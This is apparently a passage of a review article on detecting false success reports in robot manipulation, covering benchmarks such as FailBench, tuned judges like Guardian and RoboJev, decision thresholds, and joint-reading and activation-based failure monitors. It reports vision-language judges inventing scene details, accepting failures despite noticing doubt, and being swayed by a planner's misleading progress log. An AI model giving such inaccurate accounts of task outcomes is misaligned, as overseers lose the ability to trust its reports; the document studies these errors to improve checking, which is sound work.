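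*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) also describes how an agent that imitates a faulty record may save its own faulty run as a new example. When the experimenters added errors to the starting memory of AgentDriver, a language-model agent for driving, its performance fell rapidly within 500 runs. This happened even when the agent could not add new records, so the initial errors did harm without spreading.

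Memory of earlier episodes helped the planners in Hu and colleagues' study. A VLM summarised ten earlier episodes of the same task, using a record that marked each command as completed or not. With these summaries, the success rate rose from 52.4% to 60.0% on long tasks and from 72.6% to 80.3% on reasoning tasks. Hu and colleagues did not test summaries based on false labels. Shaji and colleagues propose having a person or a separate model check each claim of success before the robot stores it.

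## FailBench: vision-language models as outside judges

A robot's software can check the planner's claim by showing a recording of the attempt to a separate VLM and asking whether it worked. The fresh judge in RUIBench did this fairly well, but only on simulated tasks that the researchers had selected partly for how well it did. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, September 2026) tested such judges on recordings from many laboratories, covering 2,197 attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources. Thirteen models each received the instruction and recording for every attempt and answered yes or no to whether the robot had succeeded.

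### Independent sources and natural failures

Developers usually test a success detector on recordings from a single project, where the robot, camera positions, kind of task and rule for labelling failures stay the same, so a high score may reflect familiarity with that set-up. FailBench draws on 12 real and two simulated sources, which cover several robots and tasks such as kitchen chores, bin picking, cable clipping and assembly. Six of the real sources come from projects unrelated to testing failure detection. The success and failure labels come from the original projects, but Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

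Many benchmarks also use deliberately created failures because natural ones are hard to collect. Researchers may have a person make a mistake on purpose, edit a successful movement so that the arm reaches the wrong object, or pair a recording of a success with a different instruction. A detector can then score well by recognising traces of the procedure that created the failures. These failures can also be easier to spot than natural ones, which may be as subtle as a peg stopping just short of insertion or the gripper releasing a part slightly too early.

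Navasardyan and colleagues say that 75% of the failures in FailBench arose naturally, but by their counts the share is 72% (848 of 1,176). The 75% is the share of all attempts, including successes, that come from the eight sources with natural failures. Of the remaining failures, 168 were staged on a robot, 100 come from two sources that constructed their failures after recording, and 60 have no documented origin.

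### The scores

The main score is the average balanced accuracy over 13 sources, weighted equally. The fourteenth source, REFLECT, contains only failures, so it has no balanced accuracy. The table also shows the scores on all attempts pooled and on REASSEMBLE, a set of assembly recordings.

| Model | Trained for | Average | Pooled | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General use | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
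| Gemma-4-31B | General use | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General use | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General use | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General use | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Robot failures | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Robot failures | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | Robot failures | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
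| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General use | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Robot failures | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Robot failures | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash has the highest average but gets roughly one judgement in four wrong. Its lead over Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model, is too small to matter. Gemma is ahead when all attempts are pooled, and in a second run the averages were 0.773 for Gemini and 0.768 for Gemma.

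Scores on single sources are less stable. Between the two runs, Gemini's score rose from 0.60 to 0.66 on RH20T, a large collection of remotely controlled robot movements, and the share of REFLECT's failures it detected rose from 40% to 57%.

The two best models scored higher on average when failures were staged or constructed. Gemini averaged 0.81 on the four scored sources with such failures and 0.74 on the eight with natural failures, and Gemma averaged 0.81 and 0.72. The sources also differ in robots, cameras and tasks, so staging may not explain the whole gap. Staged failures are also not always easy to detect, as Gemini missed many of the scripted failures in REFLECT.

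Simulated recordings were a reasonable guide to which judges are better. The 13 models ranked in almost exactly the same order on simulated recordings as on real ones, and they scored only about 1.3 points higher on the simulated ones on average.

### Tuning on robot failures

All five models tuned to judge robot attempts scored below every general model except the smallest, Qwen3-VL-2B. Several of the general models are much larger, so a fairer comparison is between each tuned model and the model it started from.

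| Tuned model | Score | Score of its starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that tuning made all five models worse at judging unfamiliar recordings. The evidence is weak for two of them and good for the other three. Guardian is practically tied with its starting model, and FailSense-Calvin-3B started at chance level, so its performance could hardly fall.

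Two sources from benchmarks that Guardian's own developers released raise its average. Guardian scored 0.85 on one, a set of edited recordings of household tasks, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.79. It scored 0.74 on the other, a set of recordings of a UR5 arm. Elsewhere, it scored near chance on bin picking (0.50), RH20T (0.51) and assembly (0.53), but reached 0.70 on two other sources. Without the two sources from its developers' benchmarks, its average falls to 0.60, compared with 0.64 for its starting model.

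*RoboJev* (2026), another tuned judge, shows a similar pattern. It reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on one robot arm, but in unfamiliar settings it ranked outcomes slightly worse than the model it was tuned from.

A published score can also be high because most of the attempts in the test are failures. RoboFAC-7B's developers reported 80.6% accuracy on a set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On the balanced FailBench sample from the same source, the model correctly identified all 30 failures but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

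A robot that relies on a detector tested on too few cases can fail badly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of coding agents that control physical systems, describes an agent that built its own detector for object placements and calibrated it on 16 episodes. The detector reported success in 699 later attempts, and 91% of those reports were wrong. Each reported success ended the attempt and went into the agent's memory as a fact. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

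### Motion and contact

Suppose a robot has to push a peg into a hole. It's easy to see in the recording if the robot drops the peg on the table or picks up the wrong one. But if the peg stops just short of full insertion, the arm's movement and the final scene are nearly the same as in a success. The difference may occupy a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace, and the gripper may cover them.

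The highest and lowest scores fit this explanation. Gemini scored 0.89 on the bin-picking source, where 61 of the 67 failures are attempts that ran out of time. In many of those, the item probably never reached the right bin, and that kind of failure is easy to see. On assembly, no model exceeded 0.60, and the models averaged 0.52. In those recordings, a remotely operated Franka arm aligns, pushes, twists and releases parts on a standard task board, filmed by two outside cameras and one on the wrist. With 124 recordings, even 0.60 is just over two standard errors above chance.

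Navasardyan and colleagues did not label each attempt by the kind of evidence needed to judge it, so they did not measure the effect of contact separately. In their appendix, they describe the distinction as an impression from the errors they examined. They also suggest that the models may lack information about what a correct result looks like on that board.

Physical errors are not always hard to judge either. Gemma scored 0.95 on the RoboFAC source, where the failures are bad grasps and objects in the wrong position or orientation. People staged those failures, so they may have been larger than natural ones. The size and visibility of an error probably matter more than its type.

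Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, tested visibility more directly. A simulated arm had to put a cube in a tray with a rim 2 cm above its floor. In the relevant failures, the gripper was still holding the cube in the air. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, received an image of the final scene from a low front camera. It accepted as successes none of the 160 images in which the bottom of the cube was above the rim, but 148 of the 160 in which the cube hung 1 to 1.5 cm above the tray floor, where the rim could hide the gap.

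In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues trained the arm's controller on attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successes. This raised the share of successful attempts from 66.8% to 97.0%. Among failures in which the cube was still in the gripper, the share that the judge accepted rose from 31.1% to 50.0%, because the cube was more often below the rim. But these failures became so much rarer that the ones the judge accepted fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts.

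This result comes from one judge, one camera and one task. The controller used the same height settings whether or not it released the cube, so learning to place cubes lower may also have lowered the cubes it failed to release. In a neural network controller, these two heights might not be linked.

Images can sometimes contain enough evidence about contact. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a VLM tuned to judge success kept a balanced accuracy of about 90% on gear insertion by a real robot, even from a new camera angle. Tuning a model on the task and giving it a good view may therefore help where general models fail. Force and sound data might also help. Four of the FailBench sources recorded one or both, but the models received only images and the instruction.

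### Which way the errors go

False positives are usually the more harmful error in a long job. To see how a judge comes to accept a failure, Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B wrote before its answers. It often identified the doubtful point but answered "success" anyway. When a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer, the reasoning raised the question of whether it was in the drawer "or just at the drawer?" but didn't answer it. In another case, the reasoning considered whether there was any reason to believe that the robot had failed to stack an object, and wrongly concluded that there was none.

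Some of the reasoning described things that were not there. In one attempt, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl stayed empty for the rest of the recording, but Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside. In another, the grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, but two others showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and accepted the attempt. It also judged that a bolt had been inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway.

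These examples come from one model, and the researchers chose them without a fixed procedure. They also measured the length of Gemma's reasoning, which averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones. They infer that more reasoning does not remove the bias, but difficult cases may lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. To find out whether more reasoning helps, they would need to vary the amount of reasoning on the same attempts.

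The paper's own data suggest that Gemma's answers as a whole aren't biased towards "success", although the paper describes such a bias as systematic. The published overlap between the models' errors gives a rough estimate of how often each model accepted failures and rejected successes. RoboFAC-7B rejected nearly all the successes, so a model that shares many of its errors must also reject many successes. By this estimate, Gemini 3 Flash accepted about 36% of failures and rejected about 16% of successes, while Gemma accepted only about 15% of failures and rejected about a third of successes.

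These estimates come from rounded figures and could be off by several points. Still, Gemma's errors overlap twice as much with those of RoboFAC-7B as with those of Qwen3-VL-2B, which accepted almost everything. The written reasoning may explain how Gemma comes to accept a failure, but Gemma more often rejected a success. ViFailback-8B also leaned strongly towards "failure".

Gemini and Gemma have almost the same balanced accuracy, but they could be of very different use to a robot planner. In the earlier model of a ten-step job, with an 80% success rate per attempt, the chance of finishing every step is 11% without a judge, 36% with Gemini's estimated error rates, and 58% with Gemma's. However, the job takes more attempts with Gemma, about 18 on average compared with 13 with Gemini.

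Other studies more often find that judges lean towards "success". Li and colleagues report that the judge in a system called Thea was right at 93.3% of 90 checkpoints and that all its errors were false positives. The judge in RoboTwin 2.0 accepted 61 of 101 failed runs as successful.

Text can push a judge in the same direction. In another study that the survey covers, researchers showed Gemini, Qwen and GPT judges clips in which the robot was losing progress. When the researchers added a log line that reported progress, the judges abandoned correct verdicts 10 to 35 percentage points more often than they did with a neutral line. A one-line warning that the log might be wrong removed most of this effect, and it would be easy to add to any system that shows the planner's own report to its judge.

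### Voting

The 13 models often made different mistakes, so Navasardyan and colleagues tried a majority vote of the three strongest. The vote scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best single model in that test, but cost about three times as much. On assembly, the vote scored 0.55, below the 0.60 that Gemini reached alone in the main test.

A larger improvement was possible, because at least one of the three models was right on all but 134 attempts (6%). But a majority vote fails whenever two or more models are wrong, and the models tended to be wrong on the same attempts. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together on about 40 to 45 attempts.

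### Cropping

Cropping removes the parts of the image that the judge does not need. In the FailBench test, a first model received four frames and the instruction, then drew a rectangle around the area that would show whether the attempt had succeeded. It was not told the outcome. The software cropped recordings from fixed cameras to that rectangle and left those from moving cameras whole. The judge then answered the usual question.

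With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping raised the average score from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 judgements and made 160 correct ones wrong. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but about half of the net gain came from one simulated source, SimplerEnv, where the score rose from 0.69 to 0.80. Without SimplerEnv, the average gain falls from 2.3 points to about 1.7. Scores fell on three other sources, including bin picking, which dropped from 0.92 to 0.87.

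How well the method works depends on both models. When Gemini drew the rectangles and Gemma judged, the average rose from 0.768 to 0.787, but the score on SimplerEnv did not change. When Gemma did both, the average was 0.775.

Blacking out everything outside the rectangle scored 0.784, almost as high as cropping, while enlarging the crop to the original image size scored only 0.774. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from removing distractions. Gains on assembly were small and leave most of the contact problem unsolved. Cropping raised Gemini's score there from 0.57 to 0.59, and blacking out the background raised Gemma's from 0.61 to 0.65.

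### A second view or a stricter judge

A second camera can show errors that the first one misses. In experiments by Guan and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B, judging from a front view, often accepted attempts that left the cube on the table behind the tray. A controller trained on the attempts it accepted succeeded 75.6% of the time. When the model also had to accept each attempt from a level side view, success rose to 94.0%, close to the 97.0% achieved by training on the simulator's true labels.

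Gemma's mistake with the grapes shows that extra views help only if the model uses them. Guan and colleagues asked about the second view in a separate query and required a "yes" to both, so a convincing first view could not outweigh the second. They did not compare this with showing both views at once.

Making the judge stricter takes fewer resources, but it can reject too many successes. With the tray, a higher threshold for accepting an attempt raised the controller's success rate to 89.2%. In a stacking task, a higher threshold accepted only about a third of the successes in a diagnostic set, and the controller's success rate fell from 91.4% to 72.8%. Rewording the question involves the same trade-off. Li and colleagues describe a judge that accepted 26.1% of failures on one pick-and-place task. After researchers optimised its instructions on three demonstrations, it accepted no failures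 but recognised only 68.8% of successes.

### Newer models

The FailBench panel includes none of the strongest models of late 2026. It has no Claude model, and its only OpenAI model is GPT-4o, from 2024. The November 2026 survey by Li and colleagues still lists 0.77 as the best score. Other tests have measured how well newer models judge, but their scores are not directly comparable to FailBench's.

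RUIBench offers the most encouraging evidence because its judge was GPT-6 Astra, but Guan and colleagues found a possible weakness in that model. They asked several judges whether a cube was correctly placed and, in separate queries, asked four questions about the scene, including whether the gripper was still holding the cube. A held cube always meant failure. But for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, saying that the gripper held the cube was almost unrelated to the verdict after accounting for the other three answers. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same answer counted strongly against a verdict of success in the tray task. GPT-6 Astra and Fable ran with little reasoning, so they might use the evidence better at higher reasoning settings.

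*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) gave four VLMs a harder question. The models watched simulated robots try to pick objects out of clutter and had to label each attempt as a success or one of four types of failure. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robotics, averaged 51.6% accuracy over 600 recordings, and Gemini 3.1 averaged 51.2%. Random guessing among the five answers would get 20%.

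Contact again caused many of the errors. When the gripper had touched nothing, Gemini 3.1 wrongly reported contact and an attempted grasp more than half the time. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 labeled more than half of one robot controller's successes as failed grasps. A yes-or-no test of whether the robot succeeded would remove the first kind of error, which confuses two types of failure, but not the second, which mistakes a success for a failure.

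Identifying the cause of a failure also remains difficult. In *F4R* (2026), GPT-5.6-Terra did best of several recent models on a public benchmark and identified the right cause in 65.4% of cases.

### Cases outside the benchmark

FailBench leaves out some cases that would probably be harder to judge. Three of its sources had a middle grade for attempts that were suboptimal, partly finished or nearly complete, and Navasardyan and colleagues removed those attempts to keep the labels clear. A judge on a working robot would have to decide whether such attempts count as done.

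The benchmark also covers only attempts that have ended, so it does not test the repeated checks that some systems make while the arm is moving. It does not test whether the planner ordered the right subtask either.

All the robots are arms with two-fingered grippers at a table, and only 98 recordings show two arms working together. There are no humanoids, hands with several fingers or robots that move around a building. A judge for a mobile robot may also have to work from a moving camera, and the cropping method leaves images from moving cameras unchanged.

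## Guardian and RoboJev: judges trained on robot failures

FailBench provided little evidence that tuning a VLM on robot failures makes it a better judge of unfamiliar recordings. The papers on two tuned judges, Guardian and RoboJev, show what tuning does achieve and which failures the judges still miss.

### Success as a question

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) detected task success by giving Flamingo, a vision-language model, eight frames of video and a yes-or-no question such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" The same format works for any task that can be described in a sentence, so one model can replace a separate detector for each task.

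In one experiment, a real robot arm inserted or removed gears of three sizes. Du and colleagues tuned Flamingo on about 102,000 demonstrations that people had labelled. With images from the training camera, detectors built for each task had a balanced accuracy of 98% to 99% on insertion, compared with 94% to 96% for Flamingo. With images from a second camera that neither had trained on, Flamingo stayed at about 90%, but the specialised detectors fell to between 51% and 78%.

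The tuned Flamingo had much more trouble with new tasks than with a new camera. In a simulated house, it scored 59.3% on tasks missing from its training data, compared with about 88% for people. On videos of people doing everyday jobs, it reached 99% accuracy in training but 62% on new videos. Without tuning, Flamingo performed at about chance in both settings.

### Guardian: failures made from successes

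*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) generated failures from successful demonstrations divided into subtasks. In a simulator, its software altered one subtask at a time so that the gripper stayed open, missed the object, handled the wrong object, or left the right object in the wrong place or state.

The researchers could not rerun the real recordings, so they created failure examples by editing the data. Either a language model rewrote the instruction so that it no longer matched the images, or the software replaced the final image with the first one, so that the robot appeared to have done nothing. The full dataset has more than 36,000 examples, split evenly between successes and failures.

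The real recordings this method uses all show a robot succeeding at something, so a near miss, such as a part that stops just short of its slot, can appear only in the simulated data.

Guardian is InternVL3-8B, an open-weight VLM, tuned on these examples. To check a subtask, it receives the overall task, the subtask, and images that one or more cameras took before and after the attempt, but none from during it. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict.

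In a separate test, Guardian checks plans, using the instruction, the proposed list of subtasks and one image of the starting scene. If the list leaves out a subtask, the robot can finish everything on it and still wrongly report the task done. Checking individual subtasks would not reveal the omission. Guardian detected 86% of plans with a missing subtask and 88% of those in the wrong order, but only 63% of those that used a wrong object. Overall, it correctly classified 92% of valid plans and 85% of faulty ones.

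### What Guardian misses

In the execution tests, Guardian recognised 91% of successful subtasks and 76% of failed ones. If "positive" means "done", its false-positive rate is 24%, the share of failed subtasks it accepted as done. Pacaud and colleagues report a "9% false-positive rate", but they use the term for successes that Guardian calls failures, which are false negatives under the definition used here.

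| Type of failure | Detected | Accepted as done |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 96% | 4% |
| Imprecise grasp or push | 89% | 11% |
| Gripper did not close | 86% | 14% |
| Wrong object | 85% | 15% |
| Wrong final state or placement | 61% | 39% |

The failures in the last row matter most for a planner, because action-level checks can miss them too. Guardian accepts about four in ten of them. In one case, it detected that the robot had moved a pot to the right burner, but not that the pot was above the burner instead of below it.

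Most of Guardian's errors come from misreading the images. Pacaud and colleagues had a person review its reasoning on 300 examples. Its verdict always matched its reasoning. Depending on the benchmark, 68% to 93% of its errors started with a wrong description of the scene, so better reasoning from the same description would not fix them.

The 76% may also be too high an estimate for a new robot. If every execution test example counted equally toward that figure, 87% of the weight came from datasets whose failures Pacaud and colleagues generated the same way as the training data, though with different tasks or scenes. On their recordings of a real UR5 arm, where failures arose naturally, Guardian judged 77% of subtasks correctly, the same share as GPT-4o.

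Guardian did much worse on RoboFail, a set of staged kitchen failures, when it judged complete recordings instead of single subtasks. Its accuracy on single subtasks was 86%. When Navasardyan and colleagues tested it on the 30 complete recordings from the same source, all of them failures, it recognised only 30% of them. The 86% figure includes successes, which Guardian judges better, but Guardian may also be poor at judging a whole job because it was trained to compare two images of one subtask.

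### Retries guided by Guardian

Pacaud and colleagues also used Guardian to trigger retries on the UR5 arm. The tasks were putting food in a box, arranging fruit on coloured plates and stacking cups. In half the trials, a person disturbed the scene by moving an object or swapping it for the wrong one. Guardian checked the plan and each subtask. After a failure, the robot could try again up to three times, with Guardian's reasoning as a hint. The table gives totals for the three tasks.

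| Judge | Undisturbed trials, of 60 | Disturbed trials, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 succeeded | 9 succeeded |
| InternVL3-8B, untuned | 28 | 25 |
| Tuned, without written reasoning | 41 | 33 |
| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

The benefit in disturbed trials is too large to be luck. Even the untuned judge helped there, because the robot otherwise had little chance of recovering. In undisturbed trials, the untuned judge seems to have made things worse, although a difference of six trials could be chance. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the worse results to the judge's poor ability to tell success from failure, which fits the earlier point that retrying finished work can undo it.

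In simulation, Guardian raised the average success rate on ten unfamiliar tasks from 45% to 54%, and the untuned judge raised it to 49%. Neither experiment separates the effect of checking plans from that of checking subtasks.

### RoboJev: a probability from ten frames

In October 2026, Josef Chen, an independent researcher, released RoboJev, a judge with 27 billion parameters. According to *RoboJev*, the judge receives the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera, and the final frame from any other cameras. The intermediate frames help the judge rank successes above failures. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories, its AUROC, which measures this ranking, was 0.890 with all these images and 0.776 with only the final frames.

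Josef Chen tuned an existing judge, JEV-27B-VL, on 52,598 episode records. More than half came from research collections that cover many robots. Another 10,216 were public recordings that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had labelled with confident agreement. Keeping only those recordings probably removed many near misses, and it cannot remove errors that both models make. He also made artificial failures by cutting successful recordings short or pairing them with the wrong instruction.

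RoboJev writes no explanation. The software reads the scores that the model gives to "true" and "false" as its next word, z₁ and z₀, and converts them into a probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₀)/T))

The full formula also has two offsets, which are too small to matter. The constant T, set at 0.9, controls how extreme the probabilities are. Josef Chen chose this value using separate recordings so that the probabilities would be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of attempts with a score of 0.8 should be real successes. In one example pair, a ring placed correctly on a peg scored 0.995 and a failed attempt scored 0.022.

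RoboJev is fast because it skips the explanation. A verdict takes a median of 0.26 seconds on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 4.3 seconds for Guardian with its reasoning. At $2.69 per hour for the processor, 1,000 verdicts cost about 19 cents, excluding video processing and idle time. The speed would suit a working robot, but Josef Chen tested RoboJev only on recordings.

### One robot and many

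The table compares balanced accuracy in three tests. The starting model received the same images as RoboJev, while GPT-6 Astra received only four frames from the main camera.

| Test | Recordings | RoboJev | Starting model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 arms, all held-out recordings | 268 | 95.2% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| SO-101 arms, two tasks left out of training | 80 | 92.5% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
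| Unfamiliar laboratories and robots | 459 | 78.2% | 79.4% | 77.8% |

The 95.2% result is good evidence that RoboJev can judge further attempts at familiar tasks on that set-up. The test used separate recording sessions, but six of its eight tasks also appeared in training, and some recordings came from the same workspace as the training recordings. On the two new tasks, tuning produced one more correct verdict out of 80. In unfamiliar laboratories, RoboJev did slightly worse after tuning, though the difference could be due to chance.

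The drop from 95.2% to 78.2% must be partly because the recordings from other laboratories are harder to judge, and not only because they are unfamiliar. The starting model lost almost nine points between the same two tests, and GPT-6 Astra lost more than 15. The recordings cover eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera, a small sample of the robots that a buyer might own.

A 17-point difference matters a great deal in a long job. In the earlier model, a robot must complete ten steps and succeeds on 80% of its attempts at each. If a judge's errors were split evenly between accepting failures and rejecting successes, the robot would have an 88% chance of finishing the job with the higher-scoring judge and a 51% chance with the lower-scoring one.

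RoboJev also judged 93.3% of 135 public recordings correctly. That figure leaves out another 65 recordings, almost a third of the total, because the person who labelled them could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. A robot would still have to decide whether to retry, look again or move on in such cases.

### From a probability to a decision

The software accepts the subtask as done if the probability is above a threshold. RoboJev's published accuracy is based on a threshold of 0.5, which treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. In a long job, false positives usually do more damage.

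Developers often set a higher threshold for accepting success. *VLAW* (2026) found that a tuned VLM accepted too many failures when its plain yes-or-no answers were used, so it required a probability of "yes" above 0.8. *PAKT* (2026) used 0.85 for detectors trained separately on four assembly tasks. These thresholds can't simply be copied to another judge, because a score of 0.8 from that judge may mean something different.

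A threshold can also be too high. *SeqVLA* (2025) moves on when the probability that the robot should continue its subtask falls below 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot rarely stopped when it should have, and with a threshold set too high, it stopped too early. *PALM* (2026) scored progress through each subtask and got the best results by moving on at 90%. At 70%, the robot often moved on too early, and at 100%, it did slightly worse because the score did not always reach 100%.

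The next table shows the trade-off in the ten-step model, again with an 80% success rate per attempt and retries until the judge accepts. One row uses Guardian's published error rates, and the other three use invented settings for a judge with an adjustable threshold.

| Setting | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | All ten steps done | Average attempts | All done within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
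| Lenient (invented) | 40% | 3% | 37% | 11.7 | 37% |
| Guardian's published rates | 24% | 9% | 53% | 12.9 | 53% |
| Strict (invented) | 10% | 25% | 72% | 16.1 | 65% |
| Very strict (invented) | 5% | 50% | 78% | 24.4 | 21% |

Of 100 attempts at a step, 80 succeed and 20 fail. At Guardian's rates, the judge accepts about 73 of the successes and 5 of the failures. The strict setting accepts 60 successes and 2 failures. It lowers the false share of acceptances from about 6% to 3%, but adds roughly three attempts over the whole job.

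The strictest setting works best when time is unlimited and retries are harmless. With a limit of 20 attempts it does worst, because the robot usually runs out of attempts before the judge has accepted all ten steps. Where a retry can knock over finished work, the best setting would be even more lenient.

A judge that is too strict can also hold back training. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes one run in which the judge that supplied rewards to a robot controller rarely marked failures as successes but missed many real successes. The controller's success rate stayed at around 50%, where it had started.

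Requiring a second high reading is an alternative to raising the threshold. *FurnitureVLA* (2026) normally moves on only after two high readings in a row. It also accepts an isolated high reading if another came at least three steps earlier. This filters out brief spikes, but it would miss an error that persists from one check to the next, which Hu and colleagues warn can happen.

### Setting the threshold on a new robot

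A threshold chosen on one robot may work differently on another, even if the judge still ranks attempts well. The average gap between RoboJev's probabilities and the actual success rates was 0.032 on the SO-101 arms and 0.148 in unfamiliar laboratories, where the probabilities were often too low. A strict threshold chosen on the SO-101 arms would reject more successes than intended in those laboratories and cause needless retries.

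Robometer-4B, another tuned judge in the same comparison, had an AUROC of 0.818 in the unfamiliar laboratories, but its balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 59.8%. A different threshold would probably have made it much more useful.

A developer may not need a tuned judge to get a usable score. *TOPReward* (2026) combined the probabilities that an untuned VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, gave to its answers under several prompts. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.965 on 279 recordings, compared with 0.930 for Robometer-4B.

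Either kind of judge needs testing on the robot that will use it. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes setting the threshold so that the judge accepts a chosen share of known successes, then measuring how many separate failures and near misses it also accepts. Developers can also use local recordings to tune the judge. In *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, Luo (2024) found that a handful of attempts from the target setting could train an accurate detector, although it transferred poorly to other settings.

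A small local test gives only a rough estimate of a judge's false-positive rate. If a judge rejects all 20 failures in a test, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 60 failures, the limit falls to about 5%. The failures in the test also need to be as subtle as the ones the robot will produce.

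## Finding false successes in joint readings and in the controller

FailBench, Guardian and RoboJev all rely on camera images. Each attempt also produces joint readings, and the internal calculations of the model that moves the robot can be recorded. Both are easy to collect, and neither depends on the planner's assessment of the attempt. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) tested how many of a robot's false reports of success can be detected from its joint readings.

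### Episodes that passed a cheap check

Bedi used a simulated two-armed robot to transfer a cube and to insert a peg into a socket. A scripted controller performed both tasks. To produce failures, Bedi made small random changes to the object's position and orientation and varied its friction, and the physics simulation determined the outcome.

Each episode had two labels. The first was the true outcome, taken from the simulator's record of where the object ended up. The second, the "flag", came from a simple rule that used only proprioception and stood in for a robot's own success check. Bedi kept only episodes that the rule flagged as successes, 500 for each task. Of these, 238 transfers (47.6%) and 159 insertions (31.8%) had actually failed.

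These percentages don't measure how often robots wrongly report success in normal use, because they depend on how far Bedi disturbed the objects and how lax the rule was. They are percentages of success claims, and Bedi does not report how many episodes the rule rejected, so they don't show what share of failures the rule missed. A fixed rule, not a language model, made the claims.

### Joint readings against images

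Bedi then trained two detectors to tell real successes from false ones. Both used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. One detector used 39 summaries of the joints' velocities, such as each joint's peak. The other used three numbers from the final camera image, giving the object's position and its area in pixels. The table shows their results on 150 test episodes per task, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

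| Task | Detector | False successes caught | True successes accepted | False share of accepted episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Joint velocities | 69 of 71 (97%) | 77 of 79 (97%) | 3% |
| Transfer | Final image | 70 of 71 (99%) | 78 of 79 (99%) | 1% |
| Insertion | Joint velocities | 31 of 48 (65%) | 83 of 102 (81%) | 17% |
| Insertion | Final image | 45 of 48 (94%) | 101 of 102 (99%) | 3% |

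Bedi reports no detector that combined joint data with images. Such a detector could have improved little on images alone in these episodes, because the image-only detector missed only one false transfer and three false insertions. Adding force readings to the joint data made no measurable difference.

Bedi's explanation is that a failed transfer changes the weight the arm carries, which alters how its joints move. When a peg fails to seat, the arms may move almost as they do in a success, but the peg visibly ends up in a different place.

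The load is probably not the whole explanation. It can only matter once an arm is holding the cube, but the velocities of true and false transfers were about as distinguishable in the first 100 steps as in the next 100. Bedi points out that in the insertion task, the controller steers towards the peg's actual position, so the arm's path indicates where the peg started, and some starting positions are harder than others. The same may be true of the cube, so the joint detector may have been partly predicting failures from difficult starts. It could not do this as well with a controller that moved differently.

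The joint results are also optimistic because the simulator has no sensor noise. In the first 100 steps of the transfer task, the average velocity measure was 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones. This gap separates the groups only because the simulated episodes hardly vary, and a real robot's sensor noise would hide it. The gap in the next 100 steps was larger, at about 4%, so some of the signal might still be detectable. Bedi treats the 97% and 65% as upper bounds.

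The image results are also optimistic, because the software found the object by its colour in a clean simulated picture. VLMs judging real assembly recordings in FailBench did little better than chance. Bedi's experiment is good evidence that joint readings can miss a failure that is obvious in an image, but not that a camera will catch 94% of failed insertions on a real robot.

### Reading a VLA's activations

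When a planner gives commands to a VLA, software can also monitor the VLA itself. *SAFE* (2025) uses the VLA's activations, the numbers it computes internally while choosing a movement. The researchers found that when a VLA was failing, its activations tended to enter the same region, even in different tasks. In one run, the activations entered that region after the robot dropped a pot.

A small network g reads the activations e from the VLA's last layer each time the VLA plans, and the software adds up its outputs into a failure score:

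s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

The function σ keeps each term between 0 and 1. The training data need only a label for whether each complete run succeeded. A second version replaces the sum with a network with memory. Each version takes less than a millisecond per decision.

In simulation, the version of *SAFE* with the running total ranked failed runs above successful ones with an average AUROC of 0.81 on tasks from its training data and 0.78 on new ones. The best competing method averaged 0.74 on new tasks. *SAFE* also did best on a real Franka arm, across 13 tasks with 30 successful and 30 failed runs each.

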